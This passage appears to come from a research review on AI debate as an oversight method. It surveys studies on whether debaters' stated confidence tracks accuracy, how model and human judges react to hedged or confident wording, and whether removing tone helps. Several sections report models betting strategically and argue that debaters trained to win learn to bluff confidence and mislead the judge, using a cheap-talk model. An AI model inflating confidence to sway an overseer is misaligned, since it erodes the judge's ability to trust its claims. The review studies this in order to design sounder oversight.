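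Bets barely changed when both debaters could see them. The opening bet averaged 63.5 per cent, against 64.1 when copies bet privately, a difference well within chance. Bets differed from the models' private reasoning most often in this condition, and most of the mismatched bets were higher than the private number. Some models wrote that they were betting strategically. This suggests some bluffing, but the evidence is thin because only 40 to 50 per cent of the private reasoning contained a number to compare, and the gap between mismatch rates of 20.4 and 17.6 per cent is small enough to be chance.

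The debaters were betting on whether they would win, and the motions were policy questions with no answer key, so a high bet could not be a false statement about the answer. The study found poor calibration, but it cannot show discrimination, meaning whether the more confident side tended to have the better case, because its AI jurors disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. It also did not test how a judge would interpret the bets, and a debater might bluff more to a judge who could reward it than to an opponent.

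Average confidence rose less, from 67.0 to 70.1 per cent, when the researchers told debaters to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could. This suggests that confidence rises partly because debaters tend to focus on their own case.

### Confidence about whether a claim is supported

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tests more closely whether stated confidence tracks the truth. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, instructed to act as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, each judged whether a fixed set of evidence supported a claim. They first answered alone, then read each other's arguments and answered again, giving a confidence figure both times. The 1,950 examples came from six sets with known answers, and the evidence supported the claim in half of them.

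Stated confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 in the first round and 0.606 in the second. Accuracy did not always rise with confidence. Answers given with 90 to 100 per cent confidence were right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for those given with 60 to 70 per cent confidence. An agent's second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with its first-round confidence and only 0.10 with being right, so it mostly reflected the agent's earlier opinion.

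The panel was cooperative. The advocate leaned towards accepting claims and the skeptic towards rejecting them, but either could change its verdict, and a fixed rule combined their votes. An adversarial debater has less freedom to admit doubt, so it was, if anything, easier for these agents to be frank. They also used the same model and saw all the same evidence, which tends to produce the same mistakes.

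Shared evidence makes it harder to combine agents' confidence figures, even when each figure is calibrated on its own. If two agents disagree, one with 80 per cent confidence and the other with 60, and their evidence is independent, the first is right with probability (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73 per cent. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) found in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* that this kind of formula gives overconfident results for cooperating models because their signals overlap. They corrected it by scaling down the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Halving the log-odds in this example lowers 73 per cent to 62. A judge should still favour the same agent after the correction, but with less confidence.

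### How much a rewrite could remove

AUROC gives a rough estimate of how many correct verdicts a judge would lose if confidence were flattened. Suppose a judge can learn nothing from the arguments and sides with the more confident of two debaters, one right and one wrong. If the debaters' stated confidence differs as much as confidence stated on separate questions, the judge's accuracy will roughly equal the AUROC. Without stated confidence, the judge would be right half the time. Flattening would therefore lose about 11 correct verdicts in 100 for confidence like that of Ji's second-round agents, and between 0 and 7 for confidence like GPT-5.6 Sol's. For the small models trained with a scoring rule, the loss would be about 14 to 18 on new subjects and up to 36 on the subject used in training. These losses would be smaller if both debaters' confidence mainly reflected the difficulty of the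 question, or if their arguments already showed how good their evidence was.

Those estimates concern confidence stated as a number, while flattening removes words, which may carry less information. Ji found that hedging in a sample of 3,000 of the agents' written arguments did not measurably correlate with being right, or with the agent's own confidence figure. If a rewriter had deleted those hedges, the judge would have lost almost no useful information. A confidence field could supply information missing from the wording if the model had learned to fill it in accurately. The field would add very little for a model that states 98 per cent on nearly every question.

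## Do debates go better when models share confidence scores?

Sharing confidence scores usually makes a group of models somewhat more accurate, but most of the evidence comes from cooperative debates, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Because no model has to defend a side before a judge, these experiments show what confidence scores can add when models have no incentive to inflate them.

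### Adding scores to a two-model debate

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, built a system called ConfMAD, in which GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. It works in four steps:

1. Each model answers alone and gives its reasons. Its confidence, from 0 to 100, is either a number that it writes itself or one computed from the probability it assigned to the words of its answer.
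2. A formula corrects the score. The most reliable one, Platt scaling, turns a raw score s into 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)). The researchers fit A and B beforehand, using separate questions with known answers.
3. Each model reads the other's reasons, answer and corrected score. Its instructions tell it to pay special attention to the scores and to look harder at answers with low ones.
4. After two rounds of revision, the system takes the answer of whichever model has the higher score.

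One question was about which crops people grew at Yang-shao sites in ancient China. GPT-4o-mini chose an option that included maize, with a confidence score of 71. Llama chose another, with a score of 85, and pointed out that maize comes from the Americas. GPT-4o-mini switched, citing both the argument and the score. Llama had both the better argument and the higher score, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the switch.

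The headline result comes from 2,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. GPT-4o-mini and Llama together got 78.3 per cent right without scores and 83.3 per cent with scores based on answer probabilities and corrected by Platt scaling. Each model's own accuracy helps to explain the gain:

| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Final answer of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 76.3% | 82.0% | – |
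| After debate without scores | 79.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| After debate with scores | 81.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% |

When the models debated without sharing confidence scores, Llama lost more than five points after reading a weaker partner's arguments. Sharing scores prevented that loss, but the pair still beat Llama alone by only 1.3 points, or 26 questions in 2,000, which could be chance. So the five-point gain from sharing scores comes mostly from preventing the harm that debate caused without them.

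When the two models still disagreed at the end, the version without scores picked an answer at random, while the version with scores picked the more confident model's answer. Scores could therefore raise accuracy without improving either model's reasoning. The table allows a rough correction, because a pair that settles disagreements at random should be about as accurate as the average of its two models. That average is 82.4 per cent with scores and 78.3 per cent without, so about four of the five points come from better answers by the models and the remaining point comes from better tie-breaking.

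Scores that the models wrote themselves raised average accuracy even without correction. Lin and Hooi tested two partners on four benchmarks, and across these eight combinations the average gain was 3.6 points after Platt scaling and 2.4 points without any correction. On competition mathematics, the uncorrected scores did as well as the corrected ones or slightly better. Scores based on answer probabilities needed the correction more. With Phi-4 on MMLU, the pair reached 83.5 per cent with corrected scores, 80.1 with uncorrected scores and 80.5 with no scores. Small gaps mean little here because the paper's tables sometimes differ by up to two points for the same setting.

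It is more puzzling how uncorrected scores could help when they did not identify the right answer. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini and Llama initially gave different answers and different written scores on 362 questions where one of them was right. The right model had the higher score in only 172 of these, or 48 per cent, yet the pair's final accuracy rose by more than four points. The instruction to look harder at doubtful answers may have prompted useful checking regardless of the scores. A debate with randomly assigned scores would help separate the effect of that instruction from the information in the scores.

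Corrected scores based on answer probabilities were more informative, favouring the right model in 62 per cent of such disagreements. A judge with no other information would reach about 12 more correct verdicts in 100 by following them than by guessing. But the correction reflects each model's past accuracy, so part of that gain may come from knowing which model is generally better at the subject, which would not help if the debaters were copies of one model.

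### Why weighting by confidence can help

Zhu and colleagues give a mathematical argument that sharing confidence scores should help even identical agents. They start from a result they credit to Choi and colleagues, that ordinary debate between copies of one model leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged.

In this result, an agent's belief is a tally of points for each possible answer. An agent with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for wrong ones gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. After each round, it adds one point for every answer in the group, including its own. Five such agents give three right answers and two wrong ones on average, which brings the right answer to 9 points out of 15, still 60 per cent. A particular debate can move an agent towards the right answer or away from it, but the agent's expected belief after the next round always equals its current one,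 a property that makes the process a martingale.

Zhu and colleagues change one thing. Each answer now adds points in proportion to the confidence stated with it, so that an agent's new belief in the right answer is

p′ = (a + Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ) / (S + Σⱼ wⱼ).

Here a is the agent's tally for the right answer and S is its total tally. For each agent j, wⱼ is its stated confidence from 0 to 1, and cⱼ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Setting every w to 1 gives the ordinary debate. If right answers come with confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4, belief in the right answer rises from 60 to about 63 per cent in one round, averaged over all the ways the five agents might answer. If wrong answers carry the higher confidence instead, it falls to about 56 per cent.

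The argument therefore depends on confidence being higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. This isn't the case when confidence reflects only the question's difficulty, because all the copies' answers then get the same weight.

The proof also treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, which is not exact when confidence varies. The conclusion holds approximately if each round adds little to the existing tally, but it can fail if a few very confident answers outweigh that tally. The agents in this model only count answers and never weigh reasons, so the martingale result shows that counting other agents' answers adds nothing on average, but it cannot show that arguments are useless.

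### Training agents to state and use confidence

Real agents do not apply this formula. They read the scores and write a revised answer, and they may ignore the scores or overreact to them. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first to state confidence accurately and then to use other agents' confidence in debate. The main part of the debate reward was

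R = λ₁c + λ₂[c log w + (1 − c) log(1 − w)],

apart from a scaling constant, where c records whether the agent's own answer was right and w is its stated confidence. The part in brackets is the logarithmic scoring rule that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used. Correctness had a weight of 10 and confidence a weight of 3, so an agent should have little to gain from giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

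Training caused agents to stop responding to one another and write only a final answer. To prevent this, the team added a reward, with a weight of 5, for expressions such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This brought back the appearance of discussion, but an agent could earn the reward by using these expressions without considering anyone's reasons.

In the tests, five copies of a model debated for five rounds. Some versions began from a more varied set of answers, which the researchers obtained by sampling ten and keeping five that differed as much as possible. The table gives simple averages over the six benchmarks:

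| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate trained with the confidence reward | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied start, trained with the confidence reward | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Ordinary debate did worse than a simple vote, as it had in earlier work. Debate with the confidence reward beat the vote by 1 to 2.5 points on average, with differences on individual benchmarks ranging from −0.1 to 6.2 points. This comparison overstates the benefit of confidence, because the voting models didn't get the extra training, which also rewarded right answers.

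The last two rows are a fairer test, since both versions had a varied start and debate training. The confidence reward added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama. On single benchmarks, the difference ranged from −0.1 to 5.2 points, and half of the twelve differences were below one point. Zhu and colleagues write that confidence-trained debate wins on every dataset even without the varied start, but their own figures show it losing to the version without the confidence reward in three of those twelve comparisons. The results favour sharing confidence, but the margin is too small to rely on without repeated training runs.

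### Confident agents persuade more, even when they are wrong

Confidence scores can help only if agents respond to them, but responding is harmful if the scores are poor. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) examines how often one model persuades another. Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion parameters, answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and stated its confidence, and the other criticised the answer. If they disagreed, they exchanged up to two more messages, and either could change its answer. Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2 to 89.4 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0 to 87.5 per cent.

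Both models were more likely to change their answers when the opponent was more confident. But their initial confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, partly because the instructions told them to be confident. Neither model's confidence fell below 60 per cent. In 577 cases, a first speaker that was more than 90 per cent confident gave a wrong answer and then accepted a correction.

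Accuracy rose by five to nine points even though initial confidence was only weakly related to which model was right, so the arguments probably accounted for much of the gain. Vamosi cannot tell whether the models responded to the confidence score or to a more convincing argument that came with it. Qwen3 was the more persuasive of the two models and tended to be slightly more confident, but its replies were also about three times as long. A run without scores would have helped, but there was no time for one because the full set of questions took 380 hours.

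### Combining scores after the debate

Confidence can also be useful even if the agents never see it. Elahi and colleagues ran one-round cooperative debates between 30 pairs of models, recorded each model's confidence before and after the debate, and then combined the figures. Their main method keeps a model's original answer unless debate raises its confidence by more than a set amount. It then takes the more confident model's answer and computes a single confidence figure for the system.

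The confidence rule did not make the system consistently more accurate. Compared with the better model answering alone, ordinary debate lowered a standard accuracy score by 3 to 8 points on four of the five benchmarks and raised it by 4 on MMLU. With the rule, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3. Like the confidence scores in ConfMAD, the rule mostly reduced the accuracy lost through debate.

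Elahi and colleagues also tried ConfMAD's final step alone, taking the answer of whichever model was more confident after the debate. This did about as well as always taking the answer of the model that had done better on earlier questions, which suggests that the confidence scores added little beyond identifying the stronger model. However, the models had not seen each other's scores, so this was not a full test of ConfMAD.

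The clearer benefit was in knowing which final answers to trust. The combined confidence figure separated right answers from wrong ones better than a single model's confidence did, both before and after debate. Having a person check the answers with the lowest combined confidence would therefore catch more of the mistakes. The median correction for overlapping evidence multiplied the log-odds by 0.65, which would reduce the 73 per cent in the last section's example to about 65 per cent. Removing all signs of confidence from a debate could make it harder for a supervisor to decide which verdicts to check, even if the verdicts stayed the same.

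### What removing confidence would cost

When agents have nothing to gain by bluffing, sharing scores has a modest measured benefit, averaging between two and four points in ConfMAD with written scores and one or two points in the fairer of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons. Neither figure directly measures the effect of flattening, because both teams varied the scores or the training and left the agents' wording alone. Agents could therefore still read one another's hedges and boosters in every condition. A confidence field might help more after a neutral rewrite, when no other sign of confidence is left, or it might help less if the original wording had been helping agents interpret the scores.

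Adversarial debate changes the conditions that made the scores useful. Debaters have a reason to bluff, and a supervisor may be unable to correct their scores, since ConfMAD's corrections rely on up to 1,000 questions with known answers from the same benchmark.

Lin and Hooi also tested a method closer to adversarial debate, though without confidence scores. One model had to oppose the other's answer, and GPT-4o-mini moderated and chose between them. This did worse than ordinary cooperative debate in seven of eight comparisons. The opposing model gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and then kept defending them. Adding a score would help the moderator only if the opposing model reported its low confidence in its own side.

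ConfMAD also differs from adversarial debate in who reads the scores. In ConfMAD, each model had already attempted the question and could check a confident partner's reasoning against its own. A judge in adversarial debate may have no independent answer, so a misleading score could do more damage.

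## How do judges respond to confident and hesitant wording?

People usually take confident wording as a sign of accuracy until they see the speaker make a mistake. Language models acting as judges often rate hedged statements lower even when the wording is unrelated to whether the statements are correct, although some models do this much less than others. A debate judge is probably more prone to both tendencies than the judges in most experiments, because it often cannot work out the answer for itself.

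### Model judges with an answer key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called EMBER. The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions and prepared a plain version of each, a version with a booster such as "I am confident that", and a version with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". A model judge read the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether that version was correct. Because it had the reference answer, the judge had no reason to take the wording into account.

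The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The row for GPT-4-turbo combines the paper's separate results for two sets of questions. The paper's main results appear to swap this model's figures for right and wrong answers, which makes GPT-4-turbo look like an exception that favours hedged answers.

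Every judge accepted fewer correct answers when they were hedged. Boosters also lowered acceptance, but by less. Llama-3-8B also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged. It accepted 53 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly and 13 per cent when they were hedged, so it was reacting to the hedge itself, whether or not the answer was correct.

Some of this strictness may be defensible, because about a fifth of the hedges were "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" or "seems unlikely", which can turn an answer into a refusal or a denial. But hedging barely affected human graders' accuracy. Nine people graded 100 of the answers, three people to each version, and were 87.3 per cent accurate on both plain and boosted answers and 87.0 per cent accurate on hedged ones. They too had the reference answer, so the result shows that people can look past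 wording when they can check the content, but not how they respond to it when they can't.

### Model judges choosing between two answers

A second part of EMBER is closer to debate. The judge read an instruction, such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds, and had to choose between a right answer and a subtly wrong one without a reference answer. The researchers varied the wording of each answer separately across 823 pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly.

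| Judge | Both plain | Right boosted, wrong hedged | Right hedged, wrong boosted | Right hedged, wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 89.4% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 93.5% | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 88.4% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 93.1% | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 94.8% | 90.3% | 88.3% |

A perfect rewriter would turn every pair into the "both plain" case. For Llama-3-70B, this would gain 12.7 points when the right side hedges and the wrong side sounds sure, and lose 5.0 points when the wording points the other way. So whether flattening helps depends on how often the confident side is right. Let n be the judge's accuracy with both sides plain, a its accuracy when the confident side is right, and b its accuracy when the confident side is wrong. If every debate has one boosted side and one hedged side, leaving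 the tone in is better when the confident side is right more often than

(n − b) / (a − b).

This threshold is 72 per cent for Llama-3-70B, 67 per cent for both Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, and 56 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. For GPT-4-turbo it is 95 per cent, but that figure comes from differences of only a few points.

The thresholds are above 50 per cent because the judges already chose correctly in most cases, so there were more right verdicts that misleading wording could spoil than wrong ones that helpful wording could correct. If a judge knew nothing and always followed the more confident side, a would be 100, b would be 0 and n would be 50, so keeping the tone would help whenever the confident side was right more than half the time. A less knowledgeable judge therefore has more to gain from honest confidence and more to lose from bluffing.

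In Lin and Hooi's cooperative debates, the models' uncorrected written scores favoured the model that was right in 48 per cent of disagreements, while corrected scores based on answer probabilities did so in 62 per cent. If wording were no more informative than the uncorrected scores, all five of these judges would do better with flattened text. If it were as informative as the corrected scores, four of them would. The comparison is rough because judges may respond differently to numerical scores and added phrases.

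The last column also shows that partial flattening can do more harm than leaving both texts alone. If a rewriter removes a bluffer's boosters but misses an honest opponent's hedge, the judge compares a hedged right answer with a plain wrong one. All five judges did worse on those pairs than on pairs where the wrong answer kept its boosters. For Llama-3-70B, accuracy fell from 75.8 to 72.0 per cent.

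Wording had a larger effect when the competing outputs did not always differ in correctness. In another comparison, Llama-3-70B chose between outputs from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and both, one or neither could be right. It preferred GPT-4o's output 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 22.8 per cent after the researchers added hedges to that output alone.

### Newer judges on questions they may already know

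These models are now old, and newer judges are less swayed by assertive wording in at least one test. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a public collection built around common misconceptions. A model rewrote each wrong answer in assertive language and each right answer in hesitant language, and the judge chose between them. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0 per cent of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 92.4 per cent.

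The test shows that assertive wording rarely prevents these judges from finding the right answer. It does not show how many errors the wording caused, because the team did not measure accuracy on plain versions of the same answers. The contrast in tone may also have been weaker than intended, since the printed example of a hedged answer, which begins "Nothing in particular happens", contains no hedge.

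TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so the judges may also have learned the answers beforehand. A judge that has already learned that hair does not grow after death has little need to rely on tone. Suppose confident wording from one side multiplies a judge's odds that this side is right by four. A judge that initially assigns 99 per cent probability to the right answer has odds of 99 to 1. A confident wrong answer cuts these to about 25 to 1, and the judge still chooses correctly. A judge that starts at 60 per cent has odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.375 to 1, or about 27 per cent, so it chooses the wrong side. The wording affects both judges equally strongly, but an accuracy score would show the effect only in the second.

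The judges did worse in another of Yin and colleagues' tests, where wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions. Accuracy was 78.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0 for Gemma. At least one of the right answers was also hedged, so tone may explain part of the drop. Flattening would not solve the larger problem of fabricated evidence, since a rewriter that must preserve evidence would leave the invented studies in place.

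*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) used weaker judges. One model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms, and another argued forcefully for a false answer without admitting doubt. A third chose between the answers and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. All three came from the same model family, and the five models tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Each side wrote one statement of 30 to 300 words and could not reply.

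Their main measure is the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts divided by its total confidence in all its verdicts, so confident mistakes count more. A judge that gets three verdicts wrong at confidence 0.9 and seven right at 0.5 scores 2.7 / 6.2, or about 44 per cent, although only 30 per cent of its verdicts are wrong. By this measure, most judges did best when arguments were limited to 90 to 120 words. Above that, the models diverged, with Mistral 7B making more confident mistakes and Phi-4 remaining fairly steady.

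These confident mistakes don't clearly show that forceful wording leads judges to reject the correct answer. The false side was always the forceful one, and no run reversed the styles or gave both sides the same neutral wording. When a judge accepted "Real Madrid" over the correct "Real Union" as the name of a founding club of Spain's football league, it may have been swayed by the exclamation marks or may have believed the more familiar answer. A judge from the same model family as the debaters is also likely to share their misconceptions. And the debaters had no rebuttals, which are how debate is supposed to expose a bluff.

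Wording can also influence judgements that have no answer key. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score job interviews. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, and every model tested scored the confident ones higher. Interviews differ from debates because an employer might value a confident manner for its own sake, whereas a debate judge should care about it only as evidence.

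### People and confident advisers

Experiments on human advice show more clearly how people treat confidence when they can't check the content. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked participants to estimate people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, then gave a ten-pound range. Some advisers stated confidence of 85 to 100 per cent and others 25 to 35 per cent. In each group, half the advisers were always right in the rounds that tested accuracy and half were always wrong, so confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

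The researchers measured persuasion by how far a participant moved towards the advice. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 180 and revised the estimate to 171 had moved 0.7 of the way. In the second experiment, with 377 participants, the effect of confidence depended on whether they could learn how accurate the adviser had been:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
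|---|---|---|
| Free after each photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a small price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the difference in how closely participants followed confident and hesitant advisers was small enough to be chance, and they mainly followed advisers who had been right. Without feedback, they followed confident advisers much more closely. This was reasonable given what they knew, since confidence and accuracy often go together in ordinary life. It misled them only because the experimenters had broken that link, much as a bluffing debater would.

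Confidence also discouraged checking. When feedback had a price, participants bought it an average of 1.58 times in five rounds with an unconfident adviser and 0.63 times with a confident one. Among those who never bought it, confident advisers moved people 0.83 of the way toward their advice and unconfident ones 0.42. Among those who bought it, confidence made no difference to how far they moved. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the pattern suggests that a debate judge with limited time might check the hesitant side and accept the confident side unchecked.

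*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In one experiment, which The Psychologist describes, college students compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

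MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggest that the reversal happens because people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they see evidence of how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. Using that evidence takes more than noticing confidence and accuracy separately. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge credibility but, unlike adults, did not discredit informants whose confidence was poorly matched to their accuracy.

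The reversal supports leaving tone in, at least for human judges. If a debater writes "definitely" about a claim and its opponent proves the claim false, the judge has reason to doubt the debater's other confident claims. Flattening would hide the overstatement. But the witnesses' errors were established facts, whereas debaters can dispute whether an opponent has shown an error. A judge who cannot tell whether the rebuttal succeeds is more like the participants who received no feedback.

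### Do plain statements sound confident?

Flattened text consists of plain statements, so its effect depends partly on how judges read them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the beginning of an AI system's reply to each, such as "I think it's" or "The answer is". Participants chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. They used it nearly 90 per cent of the time when the reply began with a booster or a plain statement, and about 10 per cent of the time when it began with a hedge.

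So people treated answers with no confidence marker much like answers that declared certainty. This was one small study of short factual answers, but other research also found a broader preference for strong wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used the same kind of task in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and found that people relied on strong expressions more than on moderate or weak ones.

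Flattening therefore raises the apparent confidence of hedged claims, such as the one about the fever in the rash example, to roughly the level of boosted ones. If the rewriter treats both debaters alike, neither sounds surer than the other. But a debater that relied on several tentative claims gains more from the rewrite than one that was sure of all its claims. The judge may also become too certain of the verdict after reading two arguments that express no doubt.

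Model judges can favour plain statements even more strongly than people do. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model, which scores text during training to imitate human preferences. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The replies were fragments, so the scores may not carry over exactly to full arguments, but the order is the same as in EMBER. People showed a milder dislike of hedging in the preference data used to train the reward model, where hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of the texts they chose and 5.02 per cent of those they rejected.

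Neutral rewrites therefore favour weak claims with both kinds of judge. A rewriter could avoid this by marking uncertain claims in a standard way, but it would then report confidence instead of removing it.

### Warning the judge instead

A designer could leave the text alone and tell the judge not to be swayed by tone. Yin and colleagues warned judges that confident language can mask falsehoods and that phrases such as "I think" should not count against an answer. The warning cut gpt-oss-120b's mistakes from 38 to 20 in 500 and Gemma's from 36 to 18. Claude Opus 4.6 made five mistakes with or without it. Asking each judge to review its first verdict for bias and decide again worked about as well.

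These gains may overstate the value of a warning. In every pair, the right answer was meant to be the hesitant one, so a judge could have improved just by marking down confident answers. Such a judge would do worse when the confident side was right. A fair test would reverse the styles in half the pairs, as Liu and colleagues did with the manipulations in their debates.

EMBER did vary the styles in both directions, and its simpler warning helped less. The researchers warned Llama-3-70B that markers of confidence might be deceptive, which raised its accuracy from 75.8 to 78.9 per cent when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was worded confidently. Without the warning, its accuracy was 88.5 per cent when both answers were worded plainly, so successful flattening would have gained about four times as much as the warning did. When the judge had a reference answer, the warning made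 it slightly less likely to accept hedged correct answers, with the rate falling from 91.8 to 89.3 per cent.

Having the judge reason before choosing had mixed effects. It raised accuracy to 90.5 per cent on pairs where the right answer was hedged and the wrong one boosted, which was higher than the accuracy on plainly worded pairs without reasoning. But when the judge had a reference answer, reasoning lowered its acceptance of hedged correct answers to 80.0 per cent. A designer would therefore have to test a prompt on the judge and task it was meant for, and test it again if either changed. The debiasing methods in the hiring study also helped some models, while others kept or increased their preference for confident answers.

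Recognising a manipulation may not be enough for people to resist it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they were familiar with the type of manipulation in their debate were just as likely to follow it as those who were not. Testing an explicit warning would give stronger evidence, because people may know what jargon is without expecting it in the text they are reading.

Warning the judge to ignore confidence has one clear advantage over flattening because it leaves the claims intact, including words such as "may" that can be part of the claim itself. But a judge that obeys the warning loses the same sincere signals that flattening removes, and a judge that doesn't can still be misled by a bluff.

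Showing the judge how well a speaker's confidence has matched its accuracy can preserve those signals. Zhou and colleagues gave another group of participants feedback over 50 questions, with boosters always on right answers and hedges always on wrong ones. Participants averaged 97 per cent accuracy, and after about 20 questions they used nearly every boosted answer and almost no hedged one. A separate group saw five confident mistakes early on. Its accuracy reached only 86 per cent in the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again, and its members became more willing to use hedged answers, all of which were wrong. A judge can thus learn to use a debater's wording from a record of its past claims, but bluffing can make even honest hedges harder to interpret.

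## Does confidence stay informative once debaters are trained to win?

Training debaters to win gives them a reason to sound sure whether or not they are. If sounding sure carries no penalty, the judge should eventually learn nothing from confident wording, and flattening it would remove no useful information. In real training, confidence may stay partly informative because opponents can expose some bluffs and because false positions may be harder to argue.

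### How a winning phrase loses its meaning

The main argument for flattening has four steps:

1. The judge treats a phrase such as "definitely" as evidence, so using it raises a debater's chance of winning.
2. The phrase costs nothing to write.
3. It helps an unsure debater as much as a sure one, so training reinforces it in both.
4. Once both use it equally often, it no longer separates the sure from the unsure.

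In the earlier example of two sincere debaters, the judge sided with whichever one reported the more reliable evidence, 60 or 90 per cent, and tossed a coin if they were equal. Suppose a debater with 60 per cent evidence claims 90 instead. Against an opponent that states 60, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 100 per cent. Against one that states 90, it rises from zero to 50. Bluffing therefore gains 50 points whatever the opponent does, and the judge's accuracy falls as more debaters learn to do it:

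| Debaters with 60% evidence that claim 90% | Correct verdicts in 750 debates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 525 | 70% |
| Half | 450 | 60% |
| All | 375 | 50% |

The decline continues until every debater with weak evidence bluffs. As long as some of them are honest, the debater who states higher confidence is still more likely to be right, so the judge has reason to side with that debater, and bluffing still helps debaters win. Once they all bluff, the judge can only pick at random and does no better than with flattened text.

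The argument also holds if judges prefer moderate confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is highly certain. Debaters trained before such judges would learn to sound moderately confident, perhaps by hedging on points that do not matter. Measured wording would then stop being informative too.

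### Cheap talk between opposed interests

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses a version in which an informed party knows a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a decision-maker chooses a number y. The decision-maker loses (y − θ)² and the informed party loses (y − θ − b)², where b is the informed party's bias.

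In a debate, let θ be the probability that a claim is true and y the probability the judge assigns to it. A debater with a bias of 0.1 wants y to be ten percentage points higher than θ. Exact honest reports of θ cannot last, because the debater would add ten points, the judge would learn to subtract them, and the debater would then add more.

A coarser message can last. Suppose the debater says only "low" when θ is below some boundary t and "high" when it is above. The judge's best estimates are the midpoints, t/2 and (1 + t)/2. A debater exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two estimates, so its preferred value, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

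t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, so the debater admits that a claim is weak only when its chance of being true is below 30 per cent. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no such boundary exists, and the judge learns nothing from a single message that carries no penalty for lying.

A debater rewarded only for winning is harder to learn from than one with a small fixed bias. It benefits from raising the judge's belief in its claim as high as possible, however weak the claim is. If debaters could send any message without penalty, they would all send the one that raised the judge's belief most, so no message could separate strong claims from weak ones.

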